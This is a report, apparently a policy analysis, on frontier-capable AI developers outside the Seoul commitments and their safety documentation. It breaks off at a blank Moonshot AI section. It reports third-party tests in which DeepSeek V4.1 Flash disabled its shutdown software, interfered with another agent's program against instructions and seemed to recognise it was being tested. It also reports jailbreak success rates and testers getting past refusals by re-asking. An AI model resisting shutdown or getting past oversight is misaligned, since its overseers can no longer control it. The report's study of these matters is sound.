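# Frontier-capable AI developers that never signed the Seoul commitments, and their safety documentation

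## Which capable developers stayed outside the Seoul commitments?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Tencent, whose models are among the strongest outside the United States, never signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also called the Seoul commitments. Sixteen AI companies made these voluntary promises to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, in which it names the severe risks its models might pose, sets thresholds for them, and explains what it will do when a model reaches one. Four more companies had joined by February 2025. The twenty signatories include most of the large American developers and three Chinese ones.

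Some developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments still publish safety documents. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, posted a risk management policy on its website on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company in that position is copying its rivals or meeting someone else's requirements.

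### What the signatories promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. First, signatories are to assess a model's risks across its whole lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They are to look at what the model can do, where they intend to release it and how well their safeguards work. They should also consider test results from outsiders, such as independent evaluators or their home governments.

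Each company then sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it had adequately reduced that risk. It has to explain how it arrived at them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models come to the thresholds. It can base a threshold on factors such as model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, and deployment context, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed it.

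Companies also commit to describing how they will choose and apply measures that keep risk below the thresholds, including changes to the model's behaviour and security controls for unreleased weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Paragraph IV contains the strictest promise. Each company sets out in advance what it will do if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold, continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and "in the extreme" does not develop or deploy the model at all. This promise has a large qualification, since each company judges the risk itself.

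The remaining paragraphs commit signatories to keep improving their methods, assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company, report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, and explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in the process. Signatories may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. A list of good practices accompanies the eight paragraphs and includes red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

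The signatories agreed to publish all of this in a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Two features of the Seoul commitments affect how they apply to companies that did not sign. First, they do not list the risks they cover. They don't mention biological weapons, and they mention cybersecurity only as protection for a company's own model weights, so each company decides what "severe" covers. Second, they define "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Read strictly, that definition excludes a developer whose best model trails by a few months. It would exclude Zhipu, the one Chinese company that signed at the summit, along with nearly every Chinese developer that didn't. The governments evidently did not read it so strictly when they collected signatures.

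### Who signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China. The UK government updated its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as Nvidia, the Californian company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. As of June 2026, the change log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) showed no later update.

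Governments helped assemble the list of signatories. The British government wrote in its press release that it and South Korea had "secured commitment" from the sixteen, and the deadline was the date of another government-hosted summit. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2025) reported that the organisers had also approached Chinese companies beforehand, so a Chinese company's absence from the list does not by itself show that it was not invited.

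Government brokering here means a government persuading companies to adopt a policy by recruiting signatories, setting deadlines or hosting the pledge. Peer emulation means a company adopting a policy because its competitors have one, without any government asking.

Emulation and government pressure are nearly impossible to separate as motives for a signatory's safety framework, because its rivals had frameworks and two governments were asking for one. Non-signatories are a better place to look for emulation, though a Chinese company that did not sign may well be responding to its own government.

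### Who did not

None of the following Chinese companies is among the twenty:

- DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and StepFun, which are specialist AI developers;
- Alibaba (the Qwen models), Tencent (Hunyuan, lately Hy), ByteDance and Baidu, the big internet companies;
- Huawei and Xiaomi, best known for hardware.

InclusionAI, the model-building arm of the payments company Ant Group, belongs with them because of its recent scores. Some of these companies have invested in signatories. MLex described MiniMax as backed by Alibaba and Tencent, and Zhipu as backed by Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi. A stake in a signatory doesn't bind the investor to the commitments, but several non-signatories have had an indirect connection to them for some time.

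Outside China, the clearest case is Thinking Machines Lab, an American company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in 2025, after the Seoul summit, so it could not have been among the first sixteen signatories.

A developer counts as frontier-capable here if it has released a general-purpose model at or near the level of the best downloadable ones. The evidence for this is good for Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, whose figures are below, and weaker for the others. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* notes that Baidu released a new model with public weights in November 2026, but the passage is about low prices and gives little evidence of the model's strength. ByteDance had the highest-placed Chinese entry in a November ranking of image generators, which are not general-purpose models. ByteDance, Huawei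 and StepFun are included because they train large general-purpose models of their own, but it is less certain how close they are to the frontier.

### How far behind they are

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, trail the best closed ones by months, though estimates of the gap vary a good deal with who measures it and how.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated the average lag since January at four months, or 8 index points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, between GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), both closed models from November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2. Scores for single models have wide uncertainty, and Kimi K2.6's interval of 148.4 to 159.3 overlaps with GPT-5.5's,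 so the average lag is more reliable than any one model's ranking.

Hacking is the dangerous capability on which these developers' models have been independently tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag the frontier at it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. Its headline estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

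That headline is based on GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, which signed the commitments. DeepSeek did not sign, and its V4-Pro did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The main simulated network requires a 32-step attack that the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier when it came out. So DeepSeek was further behind on the long task than the headline figure. The institute regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so its estimates of their capabilities are probably a bit low.

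V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past that by asking again. A full run on the network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro at list prices, against about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models the institute used for comparison.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that same month and narrowed the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The testers had switched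 off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results compare skill and don't show what an ordinary user could get out of each model.

By October the cyber lag looked longer again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimates it at 6 to 7 months, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

For general ability the most current index is version 5 of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, launched on 27 October. PYMNTS reported a newer leader, Claude Fable 5.2, in mid-November. Signatories and non-signatories are mixed together in the lower half:

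| Model | Developer | Signed at Seoul or later? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | yes | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | yes | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | yes | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | yes | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | no | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | no | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | yes | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | no | 31 |
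| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | no | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | no | 30 |

The scores from DeepSeek down come from Artificial Analysis's comparison page for open models. Moonshot scores well above the other non-signatories, and DeepSeek, the most famous of them, is level with Zhipu.

When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its Intelligence Index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new version gives 60% of the weight to private test sets and held-out answers, which makes it harder for a developer to do well by training on the questions, and it gives more weight to practical, multi-step tasks. Public benchmarks probably accounted for some of the earlier closeness. Still, 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* for the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Gemini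 4 Argon 25.7% on one of the new private tests, which measures whether the maintainers of a software project would accept the model's change.

The non-signatories do better on other measures. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how long before an open-weight model's release a closed model first reached the same score on a fixed index. According to a second-hand account, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), he found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and that most other open-weight models were two to six months behind. On Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranked ninth for front-end web development in late November, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to the weekly table in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Tencent's Hy4 ranked 26th in the same table, and it was second only to Kimi K3.1 Pro among the large open models in Artificial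 Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Arena votes measure what people like, which is only loosely related to what a model could do if misused.

On most of these measures, the strongest non-signatories are between two and seven months behind, and Moonshot is the closest. That margin offers limited reassurance because the release of weights can't be undone. AISI pointed out that a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, and that anyone who has the weights can often remove the training that makes it refuse. A promise to stop therefore works for such a developer only if it takes effect before release.

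### What counts as a safety framework

Non-signatories have published many kinds of safety documents. To avoid calling all of them frameworks, this report uses a stricter test based on the Seoul text. A document counts as a framework if a reader can find these six things in it.

1. Named severe risks. Signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks" with specific examples of intolerable situations. A general statement that the company values safety doesn't meet this, and neither does a list of ordinary content problems such as insults or pornography.
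2. Thresholds. The company states how much capability or risk is too much, in terms that let somebody check whether a model is over the line.
3. An evaluation method. The company says how and when it will measure its models against the thresholds, at the least before deployment.
4. Mitigations tied to thresholds. A list of safeguards is not enough; the reader has to be able to see which of them apply when a model crosses which line.
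5. A condition for stopping. The company says under what circumstances it would not develop or would not release a model.
6. A named decision-maker, with public reporting. Somebody identifiable, whether a person or a committee, decides, and the company tells the public how it is applying the policy.

The sixth goes slightly beyond the text, which refers to assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" without requiring companies to tell the public who holds them. But a stopping condition is not worth much if nobody in particular has the job of applying it, and the promise of public transparency also covers the accountability arrangements. The test leaves out the promises to keep improving and to explain how outsiders take part, because a first framework could be weak on both and still be a framework. The test also covers only documents, so a company can pass it and then ignore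 its own policy.

Test scores and system cards resemble a framework but are different kinds of safety documentation. A test score is a single measurement, such as Kimi K3's average of 17 steps out of 32. That score would be part of a framework if Moonshot had said in advance what it would do about a model that reached step 32. A system card, published around a model's release, reports the tests the developer ran on that model and what it found. Even a long and candid system card may contain no rule for the next model.

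DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a separate pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024. Singer found that its text resembles the Seoul commitments on red-teaming, transparency and organisation, in places word for word, and thought that the Seoul text had directly inspired it. The Chinese commitments go further on data security and include a line on open-source models. The main difference he found is that the Seoul commitments focus on red lines, which are levels of risk that a company treats as unacceptable, and on what the company will do if it reaches them. A company can therefore keep every promise in the Chinese commitments without writing down a threshold or a condition for stopping.

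## What did DeepSeek disclose about safety before December 2026?

DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and released R1, the model that made it famous, a month later. Most of its public safety disclosures before its December 2026 risk policy concern R1, and it published those results about eight months after the model became available for anyone to download.

### The release of R1

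R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek put the weights online on 20 January 2025 under a permissive licence, with a paper on how it had trained the model. According to a short passage on safety in the paper, DeepSeek rewarded R1 in a late round of training for being harmless as well as helpful, and checked both its written-out reasoning and its final answer for harmful content.

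DeepSeek published no safety test results when it released R1. In its December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company zero for R1 on the indicator for whether a developer evaluates a model's risks before releasing it and discloses the results at the same time as the release.

Outsiders soon produced their own safety figures for R1. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. R1's unsafe answers were also easier to classify, because most were plainly unsafe and many were very detailed.

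### The safety report in the Nature paper

In September 2025, the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed study of R1. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, a news article on the publication, described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. The article also reported that DeepSeek's team added details about R1's training data and safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

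The revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a long appendix on safety, which treats the model and the service separately. On its own website and app, DeepSeek runs what it calls a risk control system. A filter picks out conversations that may be risky, then DeepSeek-V3 reviews the answer against eleven written standards and decides whether to withdraw it. Most of the standards deal with ordinary problems such as insults, discrimination, pornography, bad medical advice and invented personal data, and one requires answers to comply with local law and policy. A single standard covers advice on hacking and on making weapons or controlled biochemicals.

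The team then tested R1 in four ways, with and without the guardrails:

- six public benchmarks of harmful requests and social bias, including one built from attacks that Anthropic had collected against its own models;
- 1,120 questions of its own, made up of 20 questions in each of 28 categories of harm, in Chinese and in English;
- translations of those questions into 50 languages;
- the same questions combined with jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse.

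For its own questions DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal, and reported that the judge agreed with human reviewers more than 95% of the time on a sample. The main results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Average on six public benchmarks (higher is safer) | Unsafe answers, own questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreak prompts | Refusals, with jailbreak prompts |
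|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 94.6 | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 93.6 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 92.2 | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 95.3 | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with guardrails | 96.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 91.5 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with guardrails | 95.0 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 85.9 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |

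(That 85.9 appears twice in the last row is a coincidence.)

With its guardrails on, R1 looks about as safe as the American models. This is also the fairer comparison between services, because the figures for other companies' models include whatever guardrails those companies run. But R1's guardrails held unsafe answers to 4.3% under jailbreak prompts mostly by refusing nearly everything, and they raised the refusal rate on plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. Claude refused 3.6% of the plain questions, with a slightly higher share of unsafe answers.

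Without the guardrails, R1 had the worst score in every safety column. On the public benchmarks, the whole drop came from HarmBench, where R1 fell from 89.3 to 35.0. DeepSeek attributed much of R1's weakness there to intellectual property, a fairly harmless kind of failure in which the model would, for example, write out the lyrics of a famous song when asked. The results on DeepSeek's own questions are more serious. DeepSeek wrote that R1 handled questions about illegal activity exceptionally well, but this holds only for the hosted service, where 6.6% of such answers were unsafe. For the model alone the figure was 28.9%, the highest of any model tested. In other languages, R1 scored 85.9 out of 100 with guardrails, close to Claude's 88.3, and 74.2 without them, close to GPT-4o's 75.2.

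Guo and colleagues concluded that open-weight models face a more severe jailbreak problem than closed ones because a locally run copy has no risk control system, and they advised developers who build on R1 to add one. DeepSeek, whose main product is downloadable weights, can't make anyone follow that advice. Missing guardrails also explain only part of R1's results. V3 has public weights too, and DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model, yet V3 without a risk control system gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts, less than half of R1's rate. Something in R1's training seems to have made it much more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

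The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later found the same weakness. Its testers ran R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 from downloaded weights. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests under publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12% for American models. The American models in the study included OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public. If gpt-oss was among the models behind the lower figure, a developer can release weights and still do much better than DeepSeek did. The US government regards DeepSeek as a rival, but CAISI's finding on this point agrees with DeepSeek's own.

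The appendix is serious safety documentation but falls well short of a safety framework. It reports how often R1 produces harmful text but includes no test of how much R1 could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a network, severe risks of the kind that many signatories' frameworks name. In a separate ethics statement, the team acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that outsiders can remove its protections through further training. The team set no level of danger at which it would have withheld the weights. It could hardly have used these results to make that decision, because it took some of the benchmark scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after release.

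Another critic of the Nature study found the appendix thin. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* lists "limited safety evaluations" among the study's ethical problems.

### Tests that DeepSeek may have run in private

In the same month as the Nature paper, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of "frontier" risks but had not disclosed the results. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, did not give the evaluation's scope or date, and got no comment from DeepSeek, according to Chang and Hsiao's account of the story in the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*.

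An undated page on DeepSeek's website, which the Stanford assessors cited in 2025, lists model safety assessments, red-team testing and an internal risk management system among the company's safety measures, but it includes no results. The risks it names are hallucination, privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. The absence of frontier dangers from this list is weak evidence, but it is plausible that DeepSeek either had not tested its models for them or did not want to publicize the tests.

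Chinese companies may have reasons not to disclose risks. Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange. She said American developers publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money, while Chinese developers that admit a model is risky can find it harder to win over regulators and investors. If she is right, DeepSeek could have adopted its rivals' testing without publishing the results.

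Tests by Chinese institutions don't fill the gap either. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models, including two from DeepSeek. But the institute anonymised most of its reported results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

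### Stanford's findings

The Stanford assessment gives a developer one point for each of many specific disclosures. Eleven of its indicators cover risk testing, mitigations, model theft and risk thresholds, and DeepSeek earned two of those points for R1. It got one for listing the risks it considers, based on the website page and its terms of use, and one for saying that it used reinforcement learning to reduce harm.

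DeepSeek's zeros include those for outside evaluation before release, contractors hired to test for risks, security against theft of the model weights, and thresholds. A developer can get the threshold point by disclosing that it uses no explicit thresholds when it releases a model. DeepSeek's zero on that item therefore means that it had not disclosed whether it uses them.

The assessors gave DeepSeek a zero for risk evaluations, writing that it had provided no information about them, although they cited the supplement to the Nature paper for other indicators. This is probably because the indicator covers only results published at the time of release, and DeepSeek published the results in the supplement months later. The comparison with and without guardrails also scored zero, probably because the relevant indicator covers the effect of safety training on the model, whereas the comparison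 measures the effect of a filter around it.

### V3.2 and V4

After the Nature paper, DeepSeek again wrote little about safety in its main technical reports. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on the model it released in December 2025, DeepSeek's researchers claim that V3.2 performs on a level with GPT-5, and that a more heavily trained variant matches Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released weeks earlier. They mention training for "human alignment" in the same stage as reasoning and agent skills.

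In *The problem with DeepSeek*, published in Transformer the week V3.2 came out, Shakeel Hashim found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's documentation. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested V3.2 and kept the results private, and he doubted that the model was capable enough to be dangerous. But he argued that developers must check for dangerous abilities before they publish a model's weights.

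V4 came with a much longer report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its contents list covers architecture, computing infrastructure, training, standard benchmarks, and trials of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but has no heading on safety. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best closed models by about three to six months, so DeepSeek knew how close it was to the frontier. The public measurements of V4-Pro's hacking ability came from AISI, which tested the model after release.

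DeepSeek published its fullest safety results after journal reviewers asked about safety, then dropped the practice for the next two model generations. By 2026, the leading American developers had been publishing safety results alongside major models for years. If DeepSeek had been steadily imitating them, it would more likely have kept up the practice or improved on it.

### The October 2026 tests of V4.1

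DeepSeek began beta testing V4.1 Flash in early September 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests*) and released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October. According to DeepSeek's model card, the training recipe was the same as before and the changes were in the data, chiefly large numbers of automatically generated tasks for AI agents. Agents act on a computer over many steps, so their failures can include actions as well as words.

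AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story from 28 October, describes tests by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent powered by the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. It used DeepSeek's public interface between 4 and 25 October, and said it had received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

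The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including those on blackmail, access to potentially dangerous tools, and shutdown when the instructions explicitly allowed it. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. That figure fell to 2% when the testers also told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program.

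The gap between 39% and 2% suggests that the model mostly obeys a clear order and that problems arise when it hasn't been given one. Fangcun's researchers similarly wrote that the model's drive to finish the job could still override caution. The improvement Reuters reported concerns the condition with explicit permission. Reuters gave no figure for earlier models under a bare warning, so readers can't tell whether 39% is better or worse than before.

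Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. If models behave better when they think they are being watched, the true rate could be higher than 39%. Testing also began thirteen days before the version's release. Fangcun may have started on the beta version, in which case the 34 evaluations cover more than one build, but Reuters doesn't explain the early start.

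These are almost certainly the same tests that Fangcun's staff discussed with Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, in November. In both accounts, Fangcun tested DeepSeek's 4.1 and found substantial improvement over earlier DeepSeek models, along with cases where the model put finishing a task ahead of its restrictions. The match isn't complete because Global Times gives no test dates, exact version or percentages. The Straits Times ran the AsiaOne story under the same headline with a Reuters credit. All of this coverage therefore relies on one group's tests, and nobody has yet reported repeating them independently.

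The interview also includes a claim that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas, again without figures. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, said that the results did not indicate problems specific to DeepSeek and that Fangcun wanted to draw attention to difficulties shared by large models. Dong Yinpeng, its chief scientist, argued that training alone can't make agents safe and that they need outside monitoring while they run. Fangcun develops safety products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the R1 results also suggest it.

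## What have the other Chinese non-signatories published?

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors have published about as little as it has on the safety of their models. In a 2026 assessment, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted safety results across hundreds of releases. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded a few companies on their practices the same year. Both stopped collecting evidence before October 2026, when several non-signatories began to announce limits on what their models can do for hackers.

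### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, Zhipu and MiniMax. The firm found published safety results for 31 of the models, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Only nine models had results at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure.

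The headline figure of 3.6% includes all 31 models with a result from any date. Counting only the nine with results at launch gives 1.1%.

| What the developer published | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result, but only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result that counted | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

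The figures in the two middle rows were calculated by subtraction. Reuters doesn't explain the 13 models in the third row, which probably came with general safety statements that SemiAnalysis did not count as results.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the firm's study, explains that the researchers gathered 741 product models and 116 research models and recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a safety finding specific to each one. The finding could be a number or a substantive conclusion, on matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A company's assurance that it had trained a model safely, or had evaluated it, didn't count.

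The researchers also did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes, which lowers the percentage for any company that releases models in families. If a developer publishes one model in eight sizes and reports tests only on the largest, it scores one in eight, even though the other seven are mostly weaker versions of the one it tested. SemiAnalysis similarly warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

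A single toxicity score was enough to count, so 31 is probably a generous estimate of how many models came with serious safety results. Many of the 857 can't have been anywhere near the frontier, and it hardly matters that nobody published a bioweapons test for a small research model in 2021.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how anyone counts sizes and versions. It includes Zhipu and MiniMax, which signed the Seoul commitments.

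Reuters gives only totals for the nine companies, so the percentage for the seven that did not sign can't be calculated separately. Those seven published at most nine results at launch between them since 2021, because that is the total for all nine companies. There are no comparable American figures. The leading American developers publish safety reports for some of their major launches, but their share would also fall well short of 100% if every small and research model were counted, as in the Chinese figures. The study shows that safety disclosure is rare in China, but it is weaker evidence of how far Chinese companies are behind American ones.

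SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies may have tested models without publishing the results. Chinese regulation makes some unpublished testing almost certain. In *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a battery of tests that companies must run and submit to regulators, which takes many staff hours. He says the overwhelming majority of that time is spent on content, meaning political and social topics that the authorities want to control. Companies could therefore have tested most of the 813 models thoroughly and still know little about whether they contribute to the severe risks covered by a typical safety framework.

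Attitudes inside the companies seem to fit this. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, concluded that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. A company that sees safety this way has little reason to publish its test results once the regulator has them. Several people consulted for the report also argued that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety.

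### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies, three of them Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Zhipu). The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas until 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They graded against absolute standards and could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

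The table includes Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade, for comparison. The numbers in brackets are on a scale where an A is worth 4.

| Area | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Zhipu (signatory) | Anthropic (signatory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | D- (0.88) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | D- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | F | D- | B- |
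| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D | B+ |

Alibaba's and Zhipu's scores differ by only a hundredth of a point, although Zhipu signed at Seoul and Alibaba didn't. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Zhipu had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba had stayed at D-. Outside China, xAI and Mistral, both signatories, also got an F, and Mistral came last.

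Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks even though the institute found that the company had not published one. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulations they work under. Its staff gave the experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area so that they would not mark a company down merely for working in a system with less voluntary publication. The D- therefore partly reflects China's regulations. But DeepSeek works under the same rules and got an F, so the experts must also have seen some difference between the two companies.

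The institute acknowledges that the main weakness of its method is that it relies on what companies publish or choose to tell it and can't verify their claims. Zhipu returned the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Returning the survey and adhering to the Seoul commitments are both indicators under information sharing, so non-signatories start at a small disadvantage in that area, although Alibaba and Zhipu both got a D there. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a policy position that a careful company could reasonably reject. Each expert's grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

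The index doesn't cover Moonshot, Tencent or ByteDance. Its selection of companies was based on an April 2026 leaderboard and each company's investment and region. DeepSeek released V4 after that selection.

### Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute described Alibaba's safety strategy as having two layers, with one team working on the Qwen models and a separate Alibaba security team. It found that Qwen did better than expected on safety benchmarks, and credited the company with "more transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity than its peers", meaning results on how readily a model acts against the intentions of the people it works for. However, Alibaba's F for risk assessment, which includes tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, suggests that its disclosures did not cover the risks that matter most for a safety framework.

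In November 2026 Alibaba changed how it released its best model, unveiling the latest flagship Qwen without the weights, so users could not download or customise the full version, according to Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg article *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The article also lists Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as companies whose recent models have weaker offensive and stronger defensive hacking abilities. Alibaba apparently gave no before-and-after scores for this.

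Withholding the weights is a stronger safety measure than it may sound, because Qwen is one of the most downloaded model families in the world. Alibaba keeps control over its hosted model that it would have lost by publishing the weights. Withholding them would also make commercial sense even if nobody were worried about hackers, because anyone who wants the full model has to get it through Alibaba or a partner, and Alibaba can charge for access. The decision applies to one model, and Bloomberg reported no commitment to do the same with the next.

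### Moonshot AI

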